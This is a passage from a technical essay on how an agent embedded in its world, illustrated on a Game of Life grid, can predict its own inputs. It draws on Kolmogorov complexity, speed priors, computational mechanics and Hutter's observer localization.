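K(y|x, m) ≤ K(y|x) ≤ K(m|x) + K(y|x, m).

Knowing the machine therefore saves at most K(m|x) bits, the length of the shortest program that computes the machine from the record. If the pattern built its model by running a fixed procedure on its readings, K(m|x) is at most the length of that procedure, apart from a constant. A model built from the record alone therefore cannot add much information about the future to what the record already contains. The pattern cannot predict fresh random bits from either the record or the machine.

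In the register example, the rule of a 20-bit linear register takes at most 20 bits to write down. Someone who knows the rule can start predicting after 20 readings, and someone who knows only that the register is linear and has 20 bits can start after 40. Knowing the rule in advance therefore saves 20 readings. The rote table needs about a million more readings than either of them because it makes poor use of its record.

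*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* starts from the same idea, that the more information the record x contains about μ, the smaller K(μ|x) becomes and the fewer errors should remain. Suppose a sensor receives the same random picture of a million black and white pixels over and over. K(μ) is about a million, so the bound on total errors allows about a million wrong guesses. After the picture has appeared once, the record contains it, so K(μ|x) has dropped to a few bits and nearly all the errors have already been made.

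### What a known machine is still good for

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and knowing the machine can save an enormous amount of it. Suppose the readings come from a good cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A few hundred readings are usually enough to determine the key, and a short program could find it by trying every key until one fits. K(m|x) is therefore small, and knowing the key adds almost no information. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and without a better attack, a computer that tries 10¹⁸ of them per second would need over ten trillion years to try them all. A pattern whose builder gave it the key can predict each reading at once.

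The same holds, to a lesser degree, for the general search over programs. To generate training data for neural networks, Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version of M that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain number of steps. With limits of 40 bits and 1,000 steps, this means running about two trillion programs for up to 2 × 10¹⁵ steps in total. The Berlekamp-Massey algorithm needs only a few thousand operations for its 40 readings because it considers only linear registers. A predictor that already has the rule needs one or a few XORs per reading.

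An agent that knows the machine can also predict what will happen in situations that have never occurred. The four-bit register never sends 0000 in normal operation. If a stray glider switches all four of its cells off, the rule gives 0 XOR 0 = 0, and the register sends zeros forever. The table of three readings predicts a 1 after 000 and is wrong at every step from then on, while the table of four readings has no entry for 0000.

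A pattern that inferred the rule from its first eight readings gets this case right, but partly by luck. A register with one extra clause in its rule, "after 0000, send a 1", would have produced the same record. Solomonoff's weights are larger for the register without the clause because its description is shorter. Someone who built the register would know whether its rule included the clause.

The glider heading for the blinker is a harder case because a preference for short programs doesn't help with it. A two-state machine that generates 0 1 0 1 0 1 takes fewer bits to describe than any account that includes the glider, so the Solomonoff predictor will give the collision very little probability. It will be wrong when the glider arrives, which the error bound allows. The pattern can predict the collision only if it gets the glider's position from something other than this sensor.

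Such prior knowledge fits into the Bayesian scheme without changing it. Hutter suggests starting with the universal weights, updating them on all earlier experience, and using the result as the new starting point. A builder could likewise give the pattern a description of its world as a first batch of inputs. The "record" then includes everything the agent has been able to read, as well as what its sensor has sent it.

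An embedded agent can sometimes predict its inputs better by reading its own memory. For example, a device on the grid might copy 10,000 random bits from a fixed part of the pattern's memory and play them to the pattern's sensor. The readings look like coin tosses to anyone who sees nothing else, and even a Solomonoff predictor with unlimited computing power will guess about half of them wrong from the readings alone. Once the pattern has worked out what the device does, it can look up each reading before it arrives. At the start, K(y|x) is close to 10,000 bits, while K(y|x, m) is only a few bits if m includes the contents of that memory.

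A correct model can also be the slower way to predict. To work out the blinker's reading 100 steps ahead cell by cell, the pattern would have to start from a block of 201 by 201 cells and compute a smaller block for each later step, which takes 1,333,300 cell updates. The direct rule is that the reading will be the same as now, because 100 is even. The rote table for the 20-bit register has a similar advantage once it is complete. If the pattern stores a whole period in order, it can find the reading a million steps ahead with one division and one look-up, whereas running the register takes a million steps. (There are faster ways to jump ahead in a linear register, but most machines don't have them.)

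### Counting the running time

Solomonoff's weights do not depend on these differences in speed. A program that needs a billion years per reading gets the same weight as a program of the same length that produces each reading at once. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposes a distribution that takes computing time into account.

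In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) argues that if a machine generates our data, that machine probably has limited computing resources too. He therefore starts from the postulate that the sequences no program can compute within time t have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t.

Coin tosses can again define the distribution. The machine starts with a budget of one instruction. Whenever it has used more than its budget, a coin toss either doubles the budget or ends the run. Whenever it needs another bit of program, another toss supplies one, and the budget halves. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output starts with x.

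Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study this distribution together with a simpler variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the time that program p takes to print x. In this variant, doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as making it one bit longer. They show that Schmidhuber's original is the same up to a constant factor, except that it has 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)). Each bit of program counts twice there because it requires a toss of its own and also halves the budget.

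The blinker shows how this affects a correct but slow model. A single simulation of the shrinking block of cells produces all of the first 100 readings in 1,333,300 cell updates, while the two-state machine needs 100 steps. If one cell update takes about as long as one step of that machine, the simulation is some 13,000 times slower, which lowers its weight as much as 14 extra bits of program would. For 10,000 readings the reduction is equivalent to 27 extra bits, and it keeps growing with the number of readings. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that if one program prints a sequence fast enough, the share of the total weight held by all much slower programs shrinks to zero as the record grows.

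A speed prior puts less and less weight on the actual machine if a faster program imitates it. This doesn't harm prediction as long as the faster program is right. But if a glider then hits the blinker, the faster program, a two-state machine, is ruled out, and the weight on a simulation of the grid has to grow back from a tiny value.

The guarantees are slightly weaker than Solomonoff's. If some program can compute a deterministic sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of errors each speed prior makes grows at most with the logarithm of the record's length. For random sequences, Filan and colleagues prove a comparable bound for their own variant, provided that a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor. Whether Schmidhuber's original also predicts random sequences well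 was left open.

In return, the speed priors are computable, though hardly practical. In the worst case, the original takes exponential time and the variant doubly exponential time. On sequences computable in polynomial time, the original takes polynomial time and the variant exponential time.

Neither speed prior can always run in polynomial time, and the proof matters for any predictor inside its world. Suppose a speed prior did run in polynomial time. Then so would a machine that computes the prior's forecast at each step and outputs the symbol it considers less likely. The prior would be wrong at every step, but its guarantee allows only a logarithmic number of errors on a sequence generated in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues remark that Solomonoff's M and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves.

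An agent inside a computable world must itself be computable, so it cannot predict well in every computable world. It has to favour some machines over others, and the speed prior is only one way to do this. Schmidhuber justifies the speed prior's penalty on slow programs by the limits of whatever computes the universe. An agent on the grid has a more direct reason for this penalty, because the grid keeps changing while the agent computes.

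### Leaving the agent out of the model

If the agent wants to predict only one quantity, it could learn to predict it directly, without modeling itself. This option came up in a discussion of *World-models containing self-models*, a post arguing that computable agents should be able to learn about themselves the same way they learn about everything else.

The post describes an agent that learns a model of how each state and action lead to the next state and reward, and plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. One action, the trap, gives a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the trap gives a reward of 5, and an ordinary action gives 1. The agent expects 5 for the trap and then 1 for each of the nine remaining steps, or 14 in total. An episode without the trap gives 10, so the agent chooses the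 trap every time and gets 5.

More experience doesn't help, because the model of what each action does is already correct. The mistake is in the search, which treats the agent's later actions as still open to choice. The post proposes adding a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. Since the agent's actions help determine the next state, this model implicitly learns how the agent behaves. The agent uses the original model for the action it is considering and the second model for everything after that. If the state shows that the agent is stuck, the agent will now expect 5 for the trap and avoid it.

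The researcher Jessica Taylor replied that this amounts to predicting the desired quantity directly while ignoring the agent. She granted that this is not a completely bad way to predict, but argued that it doesn't produce an integrated model of the world. If some property of the agent's source code affects the outcome, the agent won't find out until it has run that part of the code.

The author did not accept this summary, because the proposed model of the world contains a model of the agent, whether approximate or exact. Taylor answered with a calculation. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each one for up to t steps. The agent needs about 2ˡ × t steps in all, but a hypothesis that describes the agent has only t steps to predict what this whole computation will do. With l = 40 and t = 1,000, the hypothesis would have 1,000 steps to predict the result of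 about 10¹⁵ steps. The author agreed that this was a real problem, and both traced it to logical uncertainty.

Direct prediction is a better option than Taylor's objection implies, at least where the record covers the case. By the inequality above, a self-model learned from the agent's record contains hardly any information that the record doesn't. A state-to-state model can learn the effects of the agent's own habits, just as the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm finds the rule of a register. This requires the agent to have been in the trap before, or in something similar enough.

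Taylor is right about code that has never run. If the pattern's program contains an instruction to switch off the sensor after reading number 10,000, nothing in the first 9,999 readings reveals this. The pattern can't predict the shutoff by only extending those readings or by using a self-model inferred from them, so it has to look at its program.

Her calculation rules out simulating that program step by step, but not reading it. The pattern can find the instruction about reading number 10,000 without running any of the hypotheses that the rest of its program would consider. Some facts about a program are this easy to find, while others take as long to find as running the program would, and neither side of the exchange had a way for an agent to tell them apart.

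## Which facts about the past matter for prediction

An agent with limited memory can't keep its whole record of past inputs, but some details are safe to forget. For example, when a four-bit shift register feeds the agent's sensor, the last four readings determine all later ones, so the agent can forget the earlier readings. *Computational mechanics*, which Crutchfield and Young started with a 1989 paper, is a theory of how much a predictor can forget without predicting any worse.

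Two pasts x and x′ count as equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability:

P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every future.

A *causal state* is a class of equivalent pasts. The *ε-machine* of a process consists of its causal states and the transitions between them. For each state, the transitions specify how likely each reading is to come next and which state that reading leads to.

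### A device that sends its 1s in pairs

Suppose the sensor faces a device that repeatedly tosses a fair coin, which is possible in the random version of Life. The device sends a 0 for tails and two 1s in a row for heads. A typical stretch of readings is 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. The number of 1s between any two 0s is even.

To find the causal states, the pattern has to sort pasts by what can follow them. If it has seen an even number of 1s since the last 0 (possibly none), the device is about to toss, and the next reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the number is odd, the device is halfway through a pair and the next reading is certainly a 1. Nothing else about the past makes any difference, so there are two causal states:

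| Causal state | Next reading | Probability | New causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1/2 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1/2 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | Even |

The pattern can therefore predict as well as possible with one bit of memory, which it sets to Even after each 0 and flips after each 1. A table of the last ten readings needs far more memory and still predicts worse. About one in 32 stretches of ten readings is all 1s, which doesn't show whether the current run of 1s has even or odd length. In that case the table can only give the next 1 a probability of 2/3, although the correct probability is either 1/2 or 1.

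A pattern that starts reading in the middle of a run has the same problem until the first 0 arrives. The device is in the Even state two-thirds of the time, so with an empty record the probability of Even is 2/3. It falls to 1/2 after one 1, returns to 2/3 after two, and keeps alternating with each further 1. These extra states of partial knowledge are *transient* causal states, and the pattern leaves them permanently at the first 0.

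### Why no smaller predictor does as well

The main theorems are in Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics*. They apply to stationary processes, whose probabilities do not change over time, and they take those probabilities as given. An agent with a finite record can only estimate them. The theorems describe what a learner should aim for but, unlike Solomonoff induction, do not provide a way of learning.

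An agent can update its causal state without looking back at its record. Suppose x and x′ are in the same causal state and the reading a follows both. For any later future f,

P(a then f | x) = P(a | x) × P(f | xa).

The left-hand side and P(a | x) are both the same for x and x′, so the last factor must be the same, which means xa and x′a are in the same causal state. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls this property *unifilarity*. The next reading may be random, but the current state and that reading together determine the next state.

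Causal states also predict as well as the entire past does, simply because all the pasts in one state agree about the future. Any other way of grouping pasts that predicts equally well can only split causal states into smaller groups. If one of its groups mixed pasts from two causal states, the forecast for that group would be a blend of two different forecasts, and some future would become more uncertain than it needs to be. (Shalizi and Crutchfield allow exceptions for pasts that have probability zero.)

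They measure the memory that a set of states requires by its *statistical complexity*,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the long-run probability of state s. For the device with paired 1s, C is about 0.92 bits. A predictor that also tracked whether the number of 0s so far was odd would have four states and need 1.92 bits, without predicting any better. Among predictors that are as accurate as the whole past, the causal states have the lowest C, and any other set with the same C is just a relabelling of them.

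According to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017), a unifilar machine is already the smallest if each pair of its states differ in the probability they give some future. Here the Even state can produce a 0 next and the Odd state can't, so this machine is the smallest.

The minimum applies to an agent that wants to predict futures of every length. To predict just the next reading from the shift register, an agent would need only two groups, "0 comes next" and "1 comes next", but it could not work out its next group from its current one.

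The required memory can be much larger than the *excess entropy*, Shalizi and Crutchfield's term for the information that the past contains about the future. Suppose a different device always sends a 0 after a 1, and tosses a coin after a 0. It also has two causal states and a C of 0.92 bits, but its excess entropy is only 0.25 bits. A predictor has to store the last reading in full, even though much of that information turns out to have no effect on what comes next.

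### Hidden state, belief and causal state

A causal state is distinct from the actual state of the generating machine and from what the agent believes about that state. Suppose a box contains a switch, and a coin toss decides at each step whether the switch flips. The sensor reads 1 if it flips and 0 if it doesn't.

The hidden state is the position of the switch. If the pattern knows the starting position, it can always know the current one by counting 1s. If it doesn't, and gives each position a probability of one half, no number of readings will change that. In both cases the next reading is a fair coin toss. Every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so this process has only one causal state, and the pattern can't tell the box from an ordinary coin from the readings alone.

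Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) make this point in general in *AI in a vat*. They study how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents, starting from the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, whose inputs all come from a computer. An agent's *interface* is the probabilities of its observations, given each sequence of actions. Many machines can generate the same interface, and an agent that has access only to the interface can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is. The agent may still favour the machine with the shortest program, as in Solomonoff's weighting, but no observation through the interface can show that it picked the wrong one.

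Beliefs about the hidden state follow Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the agent's probability that the hidden state is s, then after the reading y the new probability of the hidden state s′ is

b′(s′) = (1/Z) × Σ p(y, s′ | s) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent can calculate its new belief from its old one and the new reading, so beliefs are unifilar even when the hidden state isn't. Two pasts that lead to the same belief about a given machine also give the same forecasts, and so belong to the same causal state. The converse fails, because a pattern that knows the position of the switch has two possible beliefs and only one causal state.

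Rosas and colleagues prove that beliefs differ from causal states only by this kind of duplication. For any model whose state contains only information available from the past, merging all the states that behave alike always gives the same minimal machine. For example, an agent that thinks there is a switch in the box and one that thinks there is a coin hold different beliefs about the hidden state, but merging leaves both with the same single causal state. An agent that knows its interface can therefore work out its causal state from its record, but it can't determine from that record what the hidden states are or how many exist.

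The generating machine can also have fewer states than the ε-machine, because its state doesn't have to be determined by the past. A machine with two or three hidden states may have infinitely many causal states, and *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) mentions that these can even form a fractal or a continuum. Finding the smallest generating machine is harder than finding the ε-machine. Merging states that behave alike may not produce the smallest one, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds it. If we allow hidden states to have negative "probabilities", a known method always finds the smallest machine in that wider class. But we can't then simulate the world by drawing one hidden state after another, and the states are hard to interpret.

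### Three models for an agent that acts

When an agent acts, its later readings depend partly on its actions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the ε-machine to this case with the *ε-transducer*, which groups together histories of actions and readings that lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues identify the same grouping in *predictive state representations*, which Littman and Sutton introduced in 2001. These describe the state of a world by the answers to a set of tests such as "if I take these actions, how likely am I to get these readings?" The answers to a well-chosen set determine the answers to all other tests, so the agent doesn't need to refer to a hidden state.

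The ε-transducer models the *environment channel*, from actions to readings. One could equally model the *agent channel*, from readings to actions, or the *joint process* of actions and readings that occurs when this agent acts in this world. Each has its own rule for when two histories h and h′ are in the same causal state:

| Model | Rule for the same causal state | Ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | P(readings \| h, actions) = P(readings \| h′, actions) | All future actions, including ones the agent would never take |
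| Agent | P(actions \| h, readings) = P(actions \| h′, readings) | All future readings, including ones the world would never send |
| Joint process | P(actions and readings \| h) = P(actions and readings \| h′) | Everything that this agent and this world produce together |

These models can differ greatly in size. Suppose the pattern on the grid faces a box that contains a hidden bit, and presses one of two buttons at each step. "Reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. The box then sends the bit to the sensor, but sends the wrong value one time in ten.

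The pattern is to press reset, then hold, and then hold once more if the reading after the first hold was 1. The pattern then repeats from reset.

The agent model has three states, one for each place in the routine. The next button is reset in one state and hold in the other two. The two hold states differ because, after a reading of 1, the first is followed by another hold and the second by a reset.

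The environment model has infinitely many states. Let p be the probability that the hidden bit is 1. After a reset and a reading of 1, p is 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each further hold multiplies the odds by 9 if the reading is 1 and divides them by 9 if it is 0. After two 1s the odds are 81 to 1, after three they are 729 to 1, and a long enough series of holds can push them as high as we like. If the pattern then presses hold, the probability of reading a 1 is

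0.1 + 0.8p,

which is different for every value of p. Histories with different odds are therefore in different causal states, although the box itself has only two hidden states. In the terms of predictive state representations, the single test "if I press hold, will I read a 1?" is enough to recover p, and from p the pattern can calculate everything else.

The joint process has only five causal states. The pattern's routine never holds more than twice in a row, so few values of p can come up at a time when they matter, and the next reset makes the old value irrelevant. Below, each state except Start takes its name from the readings since the last reset:

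| Joint state | Next action | Probability of reading 1 | State after a 1 | State after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reset | 0.50 | "1" | "0" |
| "1" | Hold | 0.82 | "1 1" | Start |
| "0" | Hold | 0.18 | "0 1" | Start |
| "1 1" | Hold | 0.89 | Start | Start |
| "0 1" | Hold | 0.50 | Start | Start |

When the environment model and the agent model are defined separately, a pair of their states may not contain everything relevant to the joint future. If every pair did, the joint process could have at most as many causal states as there are pairs. That limit would still be useless in this example, because one model has three states and the other has infinitely many, while the joint process has five causal states.

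### What the routine leaves out

A closer relation holds if the environment model has to predict only what follows actions that the agent might actually take. Given a history and an action, this *restricted* model returns the usual probabilities for the next reading if the agent has a positive probability of taking that action after that history. Otherwise it returns a failure symbol, and keeps returning it whatever actions come next. Two histories are in the same restricted state if the model returns the same outputs for both, including the failures.

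Every restricted state, apart from the one for failures, is then a group of one or more joint causal states. To see why, take two histories h and h′ in the same joint state. They give the same probability to each action, so the restricted model fails on the same actions after both. For an action a that it doesn't fail on, the probability of the reading o is

P(o | h, a) = P(a and o | h) / P(a | h),

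and both terms on the right are the same for h′. After a and o, the two histories are still in the same joint state, because joint states are unifilar. The argument then repeats for the next step, and for every step after it.

The restricted environment model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model. For the pattern with the box, it has six states: the five above and the failure state. In other cases it is smaller. If an agent presses a button 30% of the time in one mood and 60% of the time in another, and the button does nothing, the joint model may have to track the mood, but the restricted environment model does not. The same construction works for the agent model, where the failures are readings that the world never sends. The box's errors make every sequence of readings possible, so the restricted agent model keeps its three states and adds one for failures.

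The five-state joint model predicts the pattern's inputs as well as any model can, as long as the pattern keeps to its routine, but it doesn't help the pattern decide whether to change that routine. Suppose that in one history the pattern has just pressed reset, hold and hold, and read 1 each time, while in another it has just pressed reset and hold, and read 0 both times. Both histories put the joint process in Start, because the routine's next press is a reset, which makes the difference between them irrelevant. But if the pattern pressed hold instead, it would read 1 with a probability of about 0.90 in the first history and 0.11 in the second. A pattern that remembers only its joint state can't tell these histories apart, even if it later learns the exact rules of the box.

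The name "causal state" can hide this problem. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causality in the weakest sense possible, which they trace to David Hume, in which a cause is something its effect regularly follows. They replace the regular effect with a probability distribution over what comes next. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would happen under different circumstances only if the observer sees the whole system. An agent inside its world almost never does, and causal states are then causes only in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, for whom one series causes another if the first helps predict the second.

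An agent that plans therefore needs a model of its environment that covers at least the actions it is considering. The learner that avoids the trap in *World-models containing self-models* has such a model for its next step.

Occasionally trying another action fills the gap in the agent's joint model in principle, but it may leave the agent with too little data to learn what that action does. Suppose the pattern presses the other button with probability one in a million at each step. Every sequence of actions is now possible, so the restricted environment model never fails and has infinitely many states. Each of these needs at least one joint state, so the joint model becomes infinite too. The joint model now covers every action, but a record of a million steps contains only about one press of the other button, which is far too few to learn what that button does.

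A pattern with finitely many cells can't store infinitely many states, but it doesn't need to for this box. The odds depend only on the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset, counting the reading that followed the reset. Increasing this difference from five to six changes the probability of reading a 1 after the next hold by only about 0.00001. A pattern that stops counting at five in either direction needs only eleven values to predict the effect of both buttons almost perfectly.

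## Finding one's own inputs inside a model of the world

Suppose the pattern on the Life grid has a perfect model of its world, consisting of the rule and the present state of every cell, and enough time to compute any later state. The grid contains two sensors, each at the end of a separate blinker, and a glider is about to hit one of the blinkers. The pattern can compute exactly what each sensor will read, but it can't predict its own next reading because nothing in the model marks either sensor as its own.

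To predict its own inputs from a model of the world, an agent also needs observer localization, which picks its inputs out of the computed world. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why this step matters with a world that consists of the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, joined into one string, 11011100101... A very short program prints this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it. If our universe has a finite history, the string therefore contains a perfect description of our universe.

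But the agent can't predict its next input from the string alone, because any record it might have occurs there infinitely often, followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. If the agent knew its position in the string, it could read off everything that comes next. However, a record of n bits occurs about once in every 2ⁿ places, so stating the position takes about as many bits as stating the record.

### A world program and a read-out program

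Hutter's remedy is to count the localization as part of the theory. His *complete theory* consists of two programs. The first, q, computes the world and writes it out as a string u. The second, s, reads u and writes out the observer's inputs o. If U is a universal machine, then

U(q) = u and U(s, u) = o.

Hutter uses a video camera as a stand-in for a human observer. Its s contains the camera's position and direction, and also what the camera can detect. Of all the pairs whose o agrees with the record so far, the agent should choose the one with the smallest

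Length(q) + Length(s)

and let it run on to forecast the rest of o. If a theory gives only probabilities, the sum gets a third term, −log₂ P(record), which is the number of bits needed to encode the record with the help of those probabilities.

Locating a human observer in a model of the universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so singling out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest might take a tenth of that. Even for the shortest program, the observer's location would add less than 1% to the length. A theory can therefore be good even if it places its observer somewhere unremarkable in a huge universe.

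The same accounting applies to the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model of the planets. The Sun-centred model has a simpler q, but its s has to convert the planets' positions into what an astronomer on Earth would see. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would win only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s.

### Three theories of one sensor

Suppose the pattern has a record of 10,000 varied readings and three theories that fit it. (All the numbers are invented.) In the first theory, the world is a single Life grid. The rule takes 200 bits and the starting arrangement of cells takes 1,000. The read-out program uses 40 bits for the sensor's coordinates, 20 for the step at which the readings begin, and 40 for the instruction to copy that cell at every step.

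The second theory computes all worlds. Its program is only 300 bits long and runs every possible program, switching between them so that each gets its turn. Its outputs include the same Life grid, but the read-out program needs 1,200 bits to specify which program to look at, and then the same 100 bits as before to find the sensor. The third theory is the string of all binary numbers.

| Theory | World program (bits) | Finding the sensor (bits) | Total (bits) |
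|---|---|---|---|
| One Life grid | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |
| All computable worlds | 300 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| All binary numbers | 50 | about 10,000 | about 10,050 |

The program for all worlds is a quarter as long as the program for one grid, but its total is 300 bits longer once the information needed to locate the agent is included. This gap stays the same however long the record grows, and it doesn't affect the forecasts, because both theories take the agent's inputs from the same cell of the same grid. Hutter concludes that the theory of all worlds is worthless alone but nearly as good as any specific theory that someone adds to it.

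The figure of 10,000 bits for the third theory applies when s contains the position as a plain number. A cleverer s could simulate the Life grid, work out the record from it and then search for that record among the binary numbers, which would take little more than 1,300 bits. But s would then contain the entire theory of the grid and the string u would add nothing, much like the motionless blocks whose decoder did all the computing. The sum of the two lengths therefore doesn't determine where the world ends and the observer begins. Hutter suggests only tentatively that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence of an objective reality.

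The best pair need not contain the agent, either. If the record is 0 1 0 1 and so on, the two-state machine with a read-out that copies its output is shorter than any theory with a grid. The pattern then predicts its inputs correctly without finding anything it could recognise as itself. It will arrive at the grid only if the record is varied enough to justify the 1,300 bits.

Hutter justifies the preference for short theories by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length L. Unread bits can be added to the end of an l-bit program in about 2^(L−l) ways. If two programs fit our observations and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one has about 1,024 times as many padded versions, so we are that many times more likely to be in its universe. To keep the proof simple, he considers only observers who see their whole universe, so s is not needed.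 For an agent with one sensor, we must also assume that s is chosen at random in the same way.

### Bridge hypotheses

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objects that Solomonoff induction is dualistic. Its fixed rule is that the agent receives a 1 whenever the machine prints a 1, and nothing else in the machine can affect the agent. Bensinger calls this Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate but can interact. Such an agent might discover the computer it runs on, and even learn its circuits in detail, without treating that computer as itself. It would have no hypothesis in which a pill erases its memories or an anvil ends its experiences.

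He proposes replacing the fixed rule with *bridge hypotheses*, which link physical states to the agent's experiences. The agent would assign them probabilities and update these on evidence, as it does with hypotheses about physics. The open problem of how to do this is called *naturalized induction*.

The pattern on the grid needs a bridge hypothesis to interpret the readings 0 1 0 1 0 1. One theory is that the sensor cell flips at every step and the pattern experiences a 1 whenever the cell is on. Another is that the cell belongs to an unchanging block and is always on, but the link between cell and experience is reversed on every other step. The second theory has simpler physics but a more complex bridge. If a glider then leaves the sensor cell permanently off, the first theory predicts only 0s, while the second predicts that the readings will keep alternating, with 0s and 1s swapped.

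If bridges can be as complicated as we like, they can support absurd physics. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of one apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If we insist on very simple bridges, the agent will conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own experiences. The agent needs a prior that trades the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the world, and Bensinger doesn't offer one. Hutter's sum is a candidate, with s as the bridge. But s leads only from the world to the inputs, and Bensinger also wants bridges to the agent's memory, decisions and hardware, as well as bridges under which there is no experience at all.

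### The camera and the glider

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that its mixture already contains theories of this kind, namely the programs that simulate the grid and print what the sensor reads. Such a program outputs only a sequence of bits, but it contains a model of a world and a rule for reading the agent's inputs out of that world.

To test the reply, suppose that a camera on the grid sends one bit per step along a wire to a computer, which stores the bits and runs the predictor. (The computer has to be imaginary, because M is uncomputable.) The record shows a glider approaching. If the glider destroys only the camera, the wire stops carrying signals and the computer stores 0s from then on. A program that simulates the grid and prints the contents of the memory cell at the end of the wire will correctly predict these 0s from the rule of Life, without any special provision for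 broken cameras.

If the collision also destroys the computer, there will be no next input. Solomonoff's M allows for this outcome, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. The objection that the predictor has no hypothesis about the end of its inputs therefore applies to the normalized version of M, in which the two probabilities add up to 1, but not to M itself.

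Martin and colleagues also prove that for an agent that maximises reward, death, meaning the end of its inputs, is equivalent to an endless repetition of one special input with a reward of zero. As a result, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards can't be negative, but seeks it if all its rewards are negative, because zero is then the highest reward it can get.

Bensinger argues that even if a predictor has the hypothesis that its inputs will stop when its computer breaks, it will give that hypothesis almost no weight, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and nothing in the record supports it. Suppose it takes 100 bits to say "print this memory cell" and another 50 to add "until the computer breaks", because the program then has to describe a working computer. The computer has worked so far, so both rules fit the record, and the longer one gets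 only 2^(−50) times the weight of the shorter. The predictor predicts the collision, but it also predicts that it will keep receiving bits from a cell in the debris.

The result may change if the computer moves across the grid, because a rule with fixed coordinates no longer fits the record. The shortest rule might then be to search the grid at each step for a computer that matches a certain description and print the bit it has just stored. After the collision, this rule finds no computer and prints nothing. A Solomonoff predictor can therefore expect its inputs to end, but whether it does depends on which read-out rule is shortest, and no record it could have would show whether that rule was right.

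Experience only makes the predictor more confident of surviving. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one includes a 1% risk of death at every step. After 1,000 inputs, the weight of the hypothesis with the risk has fallen relative to the other by a factor of about 23,000, even if the risk is real and the agent has been lucky. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true risk. In some cases, AIXI may still consider death likely after actions it hasn't taken.

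The reply leaves two parts of Bensinger's objection unanswered. None of the predictor's programs can contain the predictor itself, so at best they contain a world in which something else is at the end of the wire. The predictor also treats its record as accurate. If a glider flips a bit in the stored record, the predictor will look for programs that print the altered record, as if the camera had sent it.

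### The agent's own program as a search key

An agent that can read its own memory can also find itself by searching for its own program. If that program is p, the read-out rule is "find where the grid runs p, and print what p receives". This rule is short for an agent that already has p, but it needs a criterion for when the grid counts as running a program. Infra-Bayesian physicalism similarly locates the agent among the computations of the universe.

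The pattern can use its program, p, to identify its own sensor when the record of readings fits more than one. In the example with two sensors, both have produced the same readings. If one belongs to a simple counter and the other to something that runs p, the pattern can tell immediately that the second is its own, and whether the glider is heading for it. With coordinates alone, it would have to wait for the readings to differ, and by then the collision would have happened.

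A long program rarely appears by chance. If the grid starts with 2⁴⁰ random cells, the probability that it contains a particular arrangement of 1,000 cells is about 2^(−960). On an infinite random grid, however, every finite arrangement appears infinitely often, so no program is long enough to be unique.

Someone might also have copied the agent on purpose. The agent can search for its program and its record together, which rules out any copy whose memory differs from its own. But if both sensors belong to patterns with the same program and record, each pattern can know the rule, the state of every cell, its program and its whole past, and still be unable to tell whether the glider will hit its own blinker.

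In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) explain why physics doesn't help with such cases. They imagine that someone will scan you while you sleep and simulate many slightly different copies of you. From the outside, there is one of you now and there will be many later, and a complete description of these events leaves nothing uncertain. No experiment that others could check would show what probability you should give to waking up as a particular copy. That probability has to come from some further principle, such as the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every observer whose situation you can't distinguish from your own.

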